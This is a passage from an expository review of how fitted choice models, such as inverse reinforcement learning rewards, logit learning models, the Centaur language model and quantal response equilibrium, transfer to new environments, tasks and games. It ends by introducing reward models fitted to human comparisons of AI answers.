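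If the destinations at the fork are swapped completely, the two explanations' forecasts differ by 46 percentage points, so an experimenter needs only a handful of choices to tell them apart. If each turn instead leads to the other destination 5% of the time, and drivers know this, 73% still go left if they like the left-hand road and 71% do if they like A. It would take about 1,900 choices to reduce the margin of error to that 2-point gap.

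Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between environments with principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. The smallest angle is always zero, so their upper limit on the reward lost in a new environment depends on the second smallest, θ. The limit is proportional to 1 / sin²(θ/2), so halving a small θ roughly quadruples it. They call their limits sufficient conditions for the worst case, and the constants in them tend to be large.

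They tried the theory on simulated agents moving across a windy grid. They fitted rewards to between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each of two agents, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. They then tested the rewards in a south wind, and on a windless grid where each action had a new effect. The rewards transferred better when the wind was stronger, because a stronger wind made the two source environments more different. The simulated agents followed the assumed choice rule exactly, which people may not do.

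Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward fitted in one environment transfers approximately to others that are similar enough. At the fork, for example, a forecaster learns little about what drivers want from rerouting 5% of turns, but the forecast is also nearly the same whichever explanation the forecaster uses.

### When people do not follow the assumed rule

The methods above assume that the choice rule is known, and the data then leave one number per state undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if the observer doesn't know how the person plans, any reward is consistent with the person's behavior.

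A partial answer is to study how people plan in situations where their reward is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. This let them infer what servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction, and they attributed the players' suboptimal choices to mistaken beliefs. Their approach replaces an assumption about planning with an assumption about the reward, and the reward is much easier to assume in a tennis match than in most of life. To use the results elsewhere, a forecaster must also assume that people plan the same way there.

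Most models assume instead that people know the true transition probabilities. Suppose the signs at the fork are swapped, so drivers who want to reach A turn left and end up in B. A researcher who has an accurate map and assumes that rewards depend only on the state will conclude that the drivers prefer B. When the council corrects the signs, she will expect 73% of drivers to turn left, but only 27% will. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that work directly from records of what happened, without estimating the transition probabilities, still implicitly assume that people know them.

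Even a slight departure from the assumed rule can cause a large error. Suppose left leads to A 55% of the time and right leads to A 45% of the time, and otherwise both lead to B. Drivers don't care where they end up, but they have a slight habit of bearing left, so 52.5% of them go left. A researcher who assumes that rewards depend only on the state has to attribute this to the 10-point difference in the chance of reaching A, and concludes that A is worth 1 more than B. If right later leads to A every time and left to B, she will predict that 27% go left, when 52.5% still do. Her prediction is off by 26 points, even though the habit moved the source data by only 2.5, because actions in the source had so little effect on where drivers ended up.

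The assumed distribution of the random terms is another possible source of error. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) notes that in a dynamic model, the researcher relies on this assumption both to estimate the reward and to solve the model for the new environment. A different distribution can therefore change a forecast even if it fits the source data equally well.

### Near-duplicate paths

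In the logit model, the value of a state rises with the number of actions available. A state with two equally good actions is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than a state with only one of them. This is reasonable if the actions are real alternatives, because the person can pick whichever suits her better on the day, but Debreu's objection applies if they are near-duplicates.

*LESS is More* (Bobu et al., 2020) describes this problem for robots that predict people's movements. The usual model assigns each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If one path goes left and an equally good one goes right, adding two near-copies of the right-hand path cuts the predicted chance of going left from 50% to 25%, just as extra buses cut the car's share. The sequential logit model makes the same prediction when the outcome of every action is certain and there is no discounting.

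Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, uses a different version of the rule that calculates long-run values as if the person will take the best action at every later step. Extra paths on the right then add no value, and she still goes left half the time. If the three right-hand paths split off at a single point, each has a probability of 17%. Rawat and Rust describe this as a bias, because paths with fewer branches get a higher probability even when the total rewards are equal. The criticism is fair if the three paths are different. If they are near-copies, this version gives the better forecast, but neither version distinguishes between the two cases.

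Near-duplicates can also distort the fitted reward. Suppose people go left half the time, but the researcher's map has one path on the left and three almost identical ones on the right. A logit model over paths can fit this only by giving each right-hand path a third of the left-hand path's weight. In a new place with one path on each side, the model will predict that 25% of people go right, when half would.

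Bobu and colleagues propose LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), a model that accounts for the similarity between paths. The forecaster then has to decide what makes two paths similar, and that definition has to hold in the target setting too. For example, a pedestrian may treat three ways across an empty square as a single route, but she may care which one she takes on market day, when there are stalls between them.

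## Predicting the same person in a different task

Applying a person's fitted reward function in a new environment assumes that she still wants the same things there. Other transfers carry over only a trait, such as how strongly she dislikes losses or how quickly she learns from experience. A model fitted to her choices in one task should help to predict her choices in another if the trait belongs to her, but not if it is a by-product of the first task.

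### Fitting on one design and predicting another

Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, formalise a test for this kind of claim. A researcher divides the conditions of an experiment into a source set and a target set. She fits each candidate model to the source conditions and checks that the standard errors are small. She then calculates each model's predictions for the target conditions and checks that they differ enough to tell the models apart. Finally, she scores the predictions against the target choices without refitting the models. A model with six parameters has no built-in advantage over a model with one, because she fits neither to the target choices.

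Predicting a random held-back part of the choices is easier than predicting choices in a different task. In a large sample, the held-back choices have almost the same frequencies as the rest, so the model that fits best also predicts best, and that is usually the most flexible one. Busemeyer and Wang show how such a model can fail outside the range it was fitted to, using imaginary shoppers whose probability of buying a product rises with its utility along an S-shaped curve. A cubic formula fitted to the lower 70% of the utilities matched the curve there better than a logistic formula did. Above that range the cubic turned downwards, so it predicted that shoppers would buy the best products less often.

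Their other example concerns the scale of a logit model. They simulated 2,000 choices for each of 29 pairs of gambles, using a formula that makes choices more random when payoffs are more variable. They fitted three models to the 17 pairs with small or medium payoffs, then predicted choices for the 12 pairs with large ones. The table gives each model's error, which is twice its shortfall in log-likelihood relative to the formula that generated the data. The source column also adjusts for the number of parameters.

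| Model | Parameters | Error on source pairs | Error on target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale, simple | 1 | 841 | 6,420 |
| Fixed scale, flexible | 6 | 45 | 74,216 |
| Scale falls with variability | 2 | 177 | 272 |

The flexible model was the best on the source pairs and by far the worst on the target pairs. A model with a fixed scale predicts more consistent choices when payoffs are larger. Suppose a person picks the better of two gambles 88% of the time, and then all the payoffs double. If utility is proportional to money, the difference in utility also doubles, and the fixed-scale model predicts that she will pick the better gamble 98% of the time. But the variance of the payoffs quadruples, and if the scale falls to a quarter of its value as a result, she will pick the better gamble only 73% of the time.

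The two-parameter model won because it shared this feature with the simulation, even though its utility function was wrong. With real choices, all the candidate models may lack the right feature, and the test can only rank the models a researcher includes. The test also assumes that a person's true parameters are the same in both sets of conditions. If a model fails, its formula may be wrong or the person's parameters may have changed.

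### Learning tasks with the same participants

Most earlier tests of this kind had fitted a model to one group of people and predicted the choices of another. In *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008) estimated each person's parameters in one task and used them to predict the same person's choices in another. Participants repeatedly chose between two buttons and learned the payoffs by trying them. In one task, one button always paid 10, while the other paid 20 nine times in ten and otherwise lost about 90. The other two tasks varied the average payoff, one with a difference in variability and one without. A second study used versions in which most of the payoffs were losses.

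Their models have three parts. A utility function sets the weight of gains relative to losses, a learning rule updates what the person expects from each button, and the logit formula turns these expectations into choice probabilities, with a scale that can rise or fall with practice. They compared two learning rules:

Delta rule: new expectation = old expectation + φ × (utility of payoff − old expectation)

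Decay rule: new expectation = φ × old expectation + utility of payoff

The delta rule changes only the expectation for the chosen button. The decay rule also shrinks the expectation for the other button, which gets no payoff. Suppose both expectations are 10 and the person presses the left button, receiving a utility of 20. With φ at 0.2, the delta rule raises the left expectation to 12 and leaves the right one at 10. With φ at 0.8, the decay rule raises the left expectation to 28 and lowers the right one to 8.

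The decay rule fitted the choices better, but it predicted the same people's choices in other tasks poorly, and its parameters were inconsistent across tasks. One possible reason is that when payoffs are mostly positive, the decay rule favours whichever button the person has just pressed. It can therefore reproduce a habit of repeating choices even when the person has learned little about the payoffs, and that habit may not carry over to other tasks.

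In *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method*, Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues (2008) ran an early test of the same kind, comparing eight models on the Iowa and Soochow gambling tasks, in which people draw cards from decks and learn which decks pay best. Each participant did both tasks, and Ahn and colleagues used the parameters from one to predict choices in the other. Models with the utility function of prospect theory, in which losses can weigh more than gains and each extra dollar matters less than the last, predicted successfully in the new task. But short-term and long-term predictions needed different learning rules, so someone who only wants to predict the next choice may need a different model from someone who must predict a whole session in advance.

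### Traits of the person or features of the task

Two papers from 2017 tested how consistent risk attitudes are in an unusually large sample of 1,507 adults. Andreas Pedroni and colleagues compared six tasks that infer a person's attitude to risk from her choices. How much risk people took, and who was more cautious than whom, varied from task to task. When prospect theory was fitted to each task, its parameters were inconsistent too. This was partly because people used different strategies in different tasks.

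Renato Frey and colleagues analysed 39 measures from the same study, including questionnaires and reports of risky activities such as smoking. The questionnaires correlated only weakly with choices in the tasks, but a factor common to the questionnaires also predicted the activities people reported. Among 109 people who returned after six months, this factor was highly stable, while behaviour in the tasks was much less stable. These results suggest that the financial adviser in the first section may struggle to predict a client's savings from her choices between imaginary gambles. Asking the client how she feels about risk may work better. However, people also reported their own smoking, so some of the agreement between the questionnaires and the activities may come from how people describe themselves.

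Learning parameters have a similar problem. In a 2022 study by Maria Eckstein and colleagues, 291 people aged 8 to 30 each completed three learning tasks in one session. Choice noise, the inverse of the scale, carried over to some extent. People whose choices were noisy in one task tended to make noisy choices in the others, and noise changed with age in similar ways across tasks. The study found no evidence that learning rates carried over, and in some cases they rose with age in one task and fell in another.

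A person does well to learn slowly and average over many results in a game where payoffs are erratic but the best option never changes, and to learn fast in one where the best option keeps changing. Someone who adapts sensibly will therefore have a low learning rate in the first game and a high one in the second. Her ability to adapt may stay the same across both games, but neither learning rate measures it.

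### How much disagreement could come from noise

Two tasks can measure the same trait and still disagree, because each measures it imprecisely. A task's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. Researchers often estimate it by giving the task twice and correlating the scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how reliability limits the correlation between two measures:

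observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25. The formula assumes that the errors in the two tasks are unrelated. The next table gives the true correlation implied by an observed one when both tasks are equally reliable.

| Observed correlation | Reliabilities of 0.3 | Reliabilities of 0.5 | Reliabilities of 0.7 |
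|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

With reliabilities of 0.5, noise halves the correlation between two tasks. Tasks that measured exactly the same trait would then correlate at 0.5, so if the observed correlation is 0.1, something other than noise must cause most of the disagreement. Noise could explain all of it only if the reliabilities were about 0.1. Reliabilities of 0.3 leave much more room for doubt, because an observed correlation of 0.3 would then be compatible with a single shared trait.

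The correction can also be too large. Scores on a test repeated after six months differ partly because people have changed, and such change can't explain a disagreement between two tasks they did on the same afternoon. The correction also increases sampling error. With 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.1, and a correction that doubles the correlation also doubles the standard error.

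Eckstein and colleagues dealt with noise more directly by working out how consistent parameters could have been across tasks, given the limits of their method. Even choice noise, their most consistent parameter, fell significantly short of that maximum. So measurement error probably explains much of the weak agreement between tasks, but not all of it.

A corrected correlation helps a researcher decide whether a shared trait exists, but it doesn't improve a forecast, because the forecaster still has only the noisy scores. In the example with an observed correlation of 0.25, a person who scores one standard deviation above average in the source task should on average score only a quarter of a standard deviation above average in the target task. The source score accounts for about 6% of the variation in target scores. Making both tasks four times as long would raise their reliabilities from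 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.4, if the extra choices were as informative as the first ones. Adding even more choices could bring the correlation closer to 0.5, but not above it.

### Centaur

All these models have a handful of parameters that a researcher chose in advance. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a large language model trained further on Psych-101. This dataset contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. For each choice, the model takes the instructions and everything the participant has done so far as input and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training raises the probabilities of the words that record people's choices.

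The last step in a language model is the softmax formula, so Centaur is a kind of logit model. But it recalculates every utility from the whole preceding text, so it need not satisfy IIA. It also has no separate parameter for a person's risk attitude or learning rate.

Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of training better than existing cognitive models did. Binz and colleagues also tested it on a familiar task with a new cover story, on a task with an altered structure, and on kinds of problems missing from the training data, and it still predicted well. These tests go further than holding back participants, but in all of them Centaur was given the person's earlier choices in the same task.

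Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur doesn't work as a model of the mind. They reported that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an order to keep giving one particular answer. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices well, which suggests that it was relying on patterns in the transcripts and not on the task it was given.

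The digit test matters more to a psychologist than to a forecaster, who doesn't need the model to forget things as people do. The results with altered instructions are a more serious problem for both. If Centaur partly ignores a task's description, it may not respond correctly when a forecaster changes the description to represent a new setting. Binz and colleagues' tests on new problems are some evidence that it does respond, but they cover only a few changes.

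Psych-101 doesn't link a participant's choices across experiments. Centaur could therefore learn how people in general behave in many tasks, but it had no examples of how a person's choices in one task relate to her choices in another.

### Cross-Centaur

Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected the missing data. They recruited 601 adults in the United States, of whom 591 let them release their data, with 261,551 valid decisions. There were 12 tasks of four kinds:

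- Bandit tasks, in which people learn from experience which options pay best.
- Trade-off tasks, which involve risk or waiting for money.
- Structure tasks, such as working out a rule for sorting figures.
- Social tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger.

Each person did all three tasks of two randomly assigned kinds, in a median time of 36 minutes.

They first made a stand-in for Centaur by training Qwen3-8B, a much smaller language model than the one behind the original, on Psych-101. They then trained the stand-in on the new data to make Cross-Centaur. Cross-Centaur takes descriptions of a source task and a target task, along with a person's choices in the source task, and predicts the same person's choices in the target task. They used about 80% of the participants for training and tested the model on the rest.

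The score is the average negative log-likelihood per choice, so lower is better. To check whether Cross-Centaur was using information about the individual, Asano and colleagues replaced each person's source choices with a stranger's, or left out the source task. On trade-off tasks, the score was 0.790 with the person's own history, 0.858 with a stranger's and 0.889 with none, which correspond to typical probabilities of 45%, 42% and 41% for the choice the person made. The person's own history also gave the lowest score on the other three kinds of task.

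However, these averages include cases in which the source and target were the same task. The next table separates these cases and shows how much the loss fell when the model was given the person's own history instead of a stranger's.

| Target task | Source: same task | Source: different task of the same kind | Source: task of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Trade-off | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
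| Structure | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

Knowing how someone handled one kind of risk helped predict how she handled another, but knowing how she played a bandit task or divided money with a stranger added almost nothing. The gains in the last column are so small that they could easily be due to chance, since the test group had only about 60 people per kind of task. On bandit tasks, the model did slightly better with no source (a loss of 0.745) than with the person's own history from another kind of task (0.754).

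Cross-Centaur beat Asano and colleagues' version of Centaur in all of these comparisons, and they conclude that behaviour transfers across kinds of task. But Cross-Centaur had also been trained on hundreds of other people doing the same target tasks. For transfers between different kinds of task, nearly all of the improvement must come from that training, because replacing the person's history with a stranger's hardly changed the result.

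They also trained a small network to predict from the model's internal states whether a person was above or below the median on a tendency. For tendencies in trade-off tasks, it was correct 75% of the time when the source was another trade-off task, but only 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the source was a different kind of task. With a source of a different kind, accuracy was 61% for bandit tasks and 63% for structure tasks, so the internal states may contain some weak information that the choice predictions did not use.

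The gains are small partly because of how the test works. When Cross-Centaur predicts a person's tenth choice in the target task, its input already includes their first nine choices there, which may be a better guide to the tenth than anything they did in another task. A history from another task should help most with the first few choices, when a forecaster most needs it, but the loss is averaged over the whole task.

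A harder test removed a task completely from the new training data, as source and as target. Cross-Centaur did better than the paper's version of Centaur on 9 of the 12 tasks and worse on 3. Seven of the nine gains were smaller than 0.01. The largest was 0.053, in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes a division of points and another can reject it. The largest loss was 0.031, in a task about sharing money. The new training therefore did little to improve predictions for tasks it didn't include.

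It is also unclear how much Psych-101 contributed. On trade-off tasks, the paper's version of Centaur did worse than untrained Qwen3-8B in two comparisons and much better in a third. Because participants finished everything in about half an hour, the data can't show whether a regularity lasts. Someone who was tired or in a hurry would have been so in both tasks. The study also leaves open whether the results would hold for another pool of participants.

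### One set of weights for six experiments

Parameters that describe a population rather than an individual can also carry over between tasks. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) ran six experiments in which 1,554 people read short stories about two characters and judged what the characters wanted or how close they were. For example, Alice and Bob buy a single burrito and take turns biting into it. Readers tend to conclude that the two are close, but less so if they were starving or had no knife to cut it.

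The model assumes that readers treat the characters' behaviour as a logit choice, with the utility

utility = w_v × desire × how far the action satisfies it − w_e × effort − w_d × risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Here risk means how much an action exposes the two people to each other, for instance by sharing saliva or secrets. Intimacy runs from 0 to 1. The reader infers the desire or intimacy that would best explain the action. A language model suggests what else the characters could have done and rates each action's effort and risk.

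Four of the experiments were about sharing food, and two were about other things, such as sleeping under one blanket or lending an unlocked phone. Chen and colleagues first fitted the weights to each experiment separately, then fitted one set to all six. Using one set lowered the log-likelihood of held-out judgements by 0.06 per participant, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.09. Weights fitted only to the food stories also predicted judgements of the non-food stories well. The correlation between predicted and actual average judgements was 0.977, compared with 0.988 for weights fitted to the non-food stories.

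Different people took part in each experiment, so this doesn't show that any individual keeps the same weights. The weights describe what American readers believe, on average, matters to other people. The tasks were also fairly similar, because all the stories had the same structure and those in the last two experiments were written to match the food stories. Chen and colleagues preregistered the experiments but not this comparison.

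Some parameters could also differ between experiments, including an exponent that works much like a scale and determines how strongly readers respond to the evidence in an action. The table shows why that matters for the weight on discomfort, w_d. In its last column, a positive number means shared weights predicted better than separate ones.

| Stories and what readers inferred | Separately fitted w_d | Exponent | Product | Effect of sharing weights on log-likelihood |
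|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food: desire | 4.24 | 0.84 | 3.6 | −0.07 |
| Food: desire and effort | 2.55 | 2.35 | 6.0 | −0.27 |
| Food: intimacy | 0.84 | 5.83 | 4.9 | −0.07 |
| Food: intimacy and effort | 1.46 | 2.96 | 4.3 | +0.11 |
| Other: desire and effort | 1.98 | 3.10 | 6.1 | +0.06 |
| Other: intimacy and effort | 0.14 | 27.03 | 3.8 | −0.02 |

The separately fitted weights on discomfort differ by a factor of 30, but when each is multiplied by its exponent, the products differ by less than a factor of two. Someone who compared only the weights would conclude that readers in the last experiment hardly cared about discomfort. The products for effort are also fairly close, between 3 and 8, while those for desire range from 7 to 84. Since one shared set of weights predicted almost as well, some of the experiments probably provide little information about the weight on desire.

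Whether the loss from sharing the weights is small depends on what it is compared with. In the second experiment in the table, the loss from sharing was 0.27 per participant, while the loss from leaving discomfort out of the model, which removes the whole effect of the relationship on utility, was only 0.34. In the experiment where readers inferred intimacy from food stories, the loss was 0.07 from sharing the weights and 4.48 from leaving discomfort out.

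## Predicting play in a different game

An action's payoff in a game depends on what the other players do, so a forecaster who carries a model from one game to another has to predict everyone's choices together. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the logit model to this case. In the logit version of a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the logit formula, with an action's expected payoff as its utility. That payoff depends on the other players' choice probabilities, which follow the same formula, so all the probabilities must be consistent with one another.

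Because the experimenter sets the payoffs in a laboratory game, she can estimate the scale by itself if players care only about their own expected earnings. Recorded choices don't usually allow this. She can then check directly whether the scale stays the same in another game.

### One game worked through

Two players each choose "first" or "second" without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

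| | Column picks first | Column picks second |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks first | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row picks second | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only her own behaviour. Here, the row player picks the first action half the time, which makes the column player's two actions equally good. The column player picks the first action 10% of the time, because the row player's expected payoff is then 0.9 from either action.

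In the logit equilibrium, let *p* be the probability that row picks first and *q* the probability that column does. First is worth 9*q* to row and second is worth 1 − *q*, a difference of 10*q* − 1. For column the difference is 1 − 2*p*. So

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(10*q* − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(1 − 2*p*)))

| Scale | Row picks first | Column picks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 50% |
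| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 3 | 80% | 15% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| No limit (Nash) | 50% | 10% |

Suppose row's payoff of 9 had originally been 1. Both models then predict that each player chooses the first action half the time. When the payoff rises to 9, Nash equilibrium implies that only column's behaviour changes, because row's probability has to keep column indifferent and column's payoffs are the same as before.

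In the logit model, the row player's choice probabilities depend on her own expected payoffs. If the column player still picked the first option half the time, the first option would be worth 4 more to the row player than the second, and at a scale of 1 she would pick it 98% of the time. The column player would respond by picking the first option less often, which would make it less attractive to the row player. In equilibrium, the row player picks the first option 89% of the time and the column player picks it 31% of the time, and it is still worth 2.1 more to the row player than the second. Experiments with games of this kind have found the Nash predictions unreliable.

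The row player's choices alone may not reveal the scale. She picks her first option 80% of the time both at a scale of about 0.4 and at a scale of 3. The column player picks the first option 44% of the time at the lower scale and 15% at the higher one, so those choices are needed to tell the two scales apart.

### Why the scale may not carry over

The scale depends on the units of the payoffs. If the payoffs above are in dollars, a scale of 1 for each dollar equals 0.01 for each cent. A forecaster who enters the payoffs in cents but leaves the scale at 1 will predict 51% and 10%, almost the Nash equilibrium.

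Converting units isn't enough to predict play when the stakes really change. In the formula, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling the scale, so the forecast changes from 89% and 31% to 86% and 19%. But if people judge payoff differences relative to the sums at stake, the scale will halve and play will stay the same.

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) reviews the evidence on fixed scales, which is mixed. Capra and colleagues explained changes in play across versions of one game, the traveller's dilemma, without changing the distribution of the random terms. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested a fixed distribution and rejected it. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution did poorly across different games, and suggested that the size of the payoffs matters. McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates changed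 as players gained experience. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that a single scale could not fit both players even within one game.

Estimates also depend on the rest of the model. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled ten data sets covering 142 games and converted all payoffs to expected cents. They fitted models in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 opponents, and a level-2 player responds to level-1 opponents. In the "quantal" versions, each response follows the logit formula. The last column of the table shows the probability, implied by their estimates, of picking the better of two actions when it is worth 10 cents more.

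| Model | Whose scale | Scale per cent | Picks the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal level-k | Level-1 players | 0.16 | 83% |
| Quantal level-k | Level-2 players | 0.56 | 99.6% |
| Quantal level-k | Level-1 players, as level-2 players imagine them | 0.05 | 62% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | All players above level 0 | 0.20 | 88% |

These estimates come from the same choices, yet the largest is 11 times the smallest. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect that the 0.05 lets the level-k model approximate such a mixture, since very noisy level-1 opponents resemble a blend of level-1 and level-0 players. A forecaster therefore has no reason to expect an estimate from one of these models to work in a different model.

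### What a good fit in one game shows

Researchers often estimate a new scale for each game, and the fit is usually close. Haile and colleagues prove that a close fit is uninformative unless the researcher restricts the random terms. If the researcher has enough freedom to choose the distribution of these terms, a quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any one game, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen.

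Suppose row picks second 80% of the time in the game above, and column picks each action half the time. First is then worth 4.5 to row and second only 0.5, so no positive scale can explain her choices. A different distribution of the random terms can. Let row's term for second be +5 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise, and let first have no term. The term averages zero, and when it is +5, second is worth 5.5, which beats 4.5. For column, first is worth 0.8 and second 0.2, so a term on second that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 makes her pick each half the time. The model then fits both players perfectly. Haile and colleagues' general proof similarly uses terms that are independent but have different distributions. They also prove the result for terms that share a distribution but depend on each other.

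The logit model rules out both kinds of freedom, so the theorem doesn't make it unfalsifiable. If both players share one scale, the frequencies in this game must lie on the curve that the first table traces. The restriction is much weaker if each player has a separate scale. The model can then fit any outcome in which the row player picks the first option more than half the time and the column player picks theirs between 10% and 50% of the time, which is a fifth of all possible combinations. For example, frequencies of 60% and 40% require a scale of 0.14 for the row player and 2.0 for the column player.

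Haile and colleagues conclude that tests of quantal response equilibrium need further assumptions, and that the most promising tests compare behaviour in different games. They don't regard their result as a criticism of quantal response equilibrium itself. In a reply to an earlier draft of their paper, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed a "regular" version in which players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often. This rules out the row player who usually picks second.

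A stronger assumption is that the distribution of the random terms doesn't change when the payoffs do. The researcher can then rank a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rose between two games, from most to least. The total probability of the top-ranked actions must not fall, however many of them she includes. When row's payoff rises from 1 to 9 and column picks the first action 31% of the time, row's first action gains relative to the second, so a row player who picked it less often than before would refute the model.

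Haile and colleagues also propose removing actions from a game. If the expected payoffs of the remaining actions stay the same, players should not become less likely to choose any of them, which is the regularity condition from the study of menus. But removing one of a player's actions usually changes how her opponent plays, and therefore her expected payoffs. Haile and colleagues avoid this by using games in which she moves first and her opponent sees her move, so the opponent's reply to each remaining action should not change.

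### Predicting games left out of the fitting

Wright and Leyton-Brown tested prediction across games. They divided their 142 games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine and scored it on the tenth, then repeated the procedure with new divisions. Their data contain 13,863 choices from games that people played without learning from earlier rounds.

Quantal response equilibrium predicted play better than models of limited reasoning without logit errors on some data sets and worse on others, including the pooled data. Quantal level-k, which combines limited reasoning with logit errors, was the best existing model overall. This makes sense for first encounters, because equilibrium requires players to anticipate correctly how noisy their opponents are, and they have had no chance to learn this. Nash equilibrium did poorly. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to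 an action that someone chose, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to add random play before they could score it.

The quantal cognitive hierarchy model, with two parameters, then predicted better than quantal level-k, with five. On an average tenth of the data, the two models gave the observed choices about 10^110 and 10^109 times the probability that random guessing did. These ratios are so large because they are products over about 1,400 choices. Per choice, each model's probability was about 1.2 times that of a random guess, or roughly 40% instead of 33% in a game with three actions. The difference between the two models was statistically significant but came to about 0.3% per choice.

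The models ranked the same way on the fitted and held-out games only 45% of the time, so it matters that the test held out whole games. But Wright and Leyton-Brown spread each study's games as evenly as they could over the ten parts, so the held-out games came from studies that also supplied games for fitting. The same person's choices could also appear in both the fitting and held-out data. The test therefore measures transfer to new games within the same studies, which is easier than transfer to a new laboratory or population.

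### Letting the noise vary with the game

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used far more games in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They generated 2,416 games with two actions per player (counting each game twice, once from each player's side) and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 Americans. Each participant played 20 games, with a new opponent each time and no feedback until the end. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 cents, and one randomly chosen game determined the bonus.

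They measured each model's "completeness", the share of a neural network's improvement over random guessing that the model achieves on held-out games. The network predicted choices directly from the payoffs. With about 39 choices per game, chance alone could produce a mean squared error of up to 0.0065 in the observed frequencies. The network's error was 0.0073, so it was probably close to the lowest error possible.

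| Model | Same parameters in every game | Noise varies with the game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | – |
| Level-1 with logit errors and risk aversion | 82% | 91% |
| Level-2, also with beliefs about the opponent's noise | 86% | 96% |

In the right-hand column, a neural network sets the scale for each game from its payoffs. In the level-2 model, a second network sets how much noise players expect in their opponents' choices. Letting the depth of reasoning vary too raised completeness only to 97%. In the preprint of the same title, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) also report 76.5% for quantal response equilibrium with one fixed scale. Adding risk aversion and separate beliefs about the opponent's noise raised this to 86%, the same as the level-2 model. On these games, adding those two features mattered more than the choice between equilibrium and limited reasoning.

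The improvement carried over to 500 new games played by 1,008 new people. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the level-1 model to the first experiment and applied it to the second, varying the scale cut the typical error in predicted frequencies from 14 percentage points to 11.

They then looked for features of the games that predict the scale. The scale averaged 9.3 in the level-2 model, and the values predicted from the features ranged from about 5 to 15. These numbers multiply a curved utility of money, so they can't be compared with the 0.20, which multiplies payoffs in cents. Choices were less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoffs. They were noisier when payoffs varied more, when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, and when the player's own highest payoff was larger. The features accounted for a third of the variation in the scale.

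Zhu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of difficulty. In the second experiment, people took longer over games that the difficulty index rated as harder, and felt less sure of their answers, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24. The strongest predictor of noise was the gap between the player's highest payoff and the opponent's, which suggests another explanation. The model assumes that people care only about their own payoffs, so if some give up money to be fair, those choices will look like noise.

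A rule linking a game's payoffs to the noise in players' choices can carry over to new games when a single noise scale can't. Zhu and colleagues tested that rule only on games produced by the same method, with two actions and stakes of at most 50 cents. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that models fitted in one social dilemma kept some predictive value in others, but the players were language models. A forecaster facing a larger or less familiar game would still need to observe some people playing it before relying on the predicted noise scale.

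## Reward models fitted to people's comparisons of AI outputs

AI developers fit choice models to people's preferences between answers, then use the fitted utilities to train the system that writes the answers. A rater reads a prompt, such as a request for a recipe, and picks the better of two answers. From many such choices, developers fit a neural network, called a reward model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook named after the whole procedure, describes the standard way to fit this model, which is by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, with the scores as utilities.

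Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model to write high-scoring answers more often.

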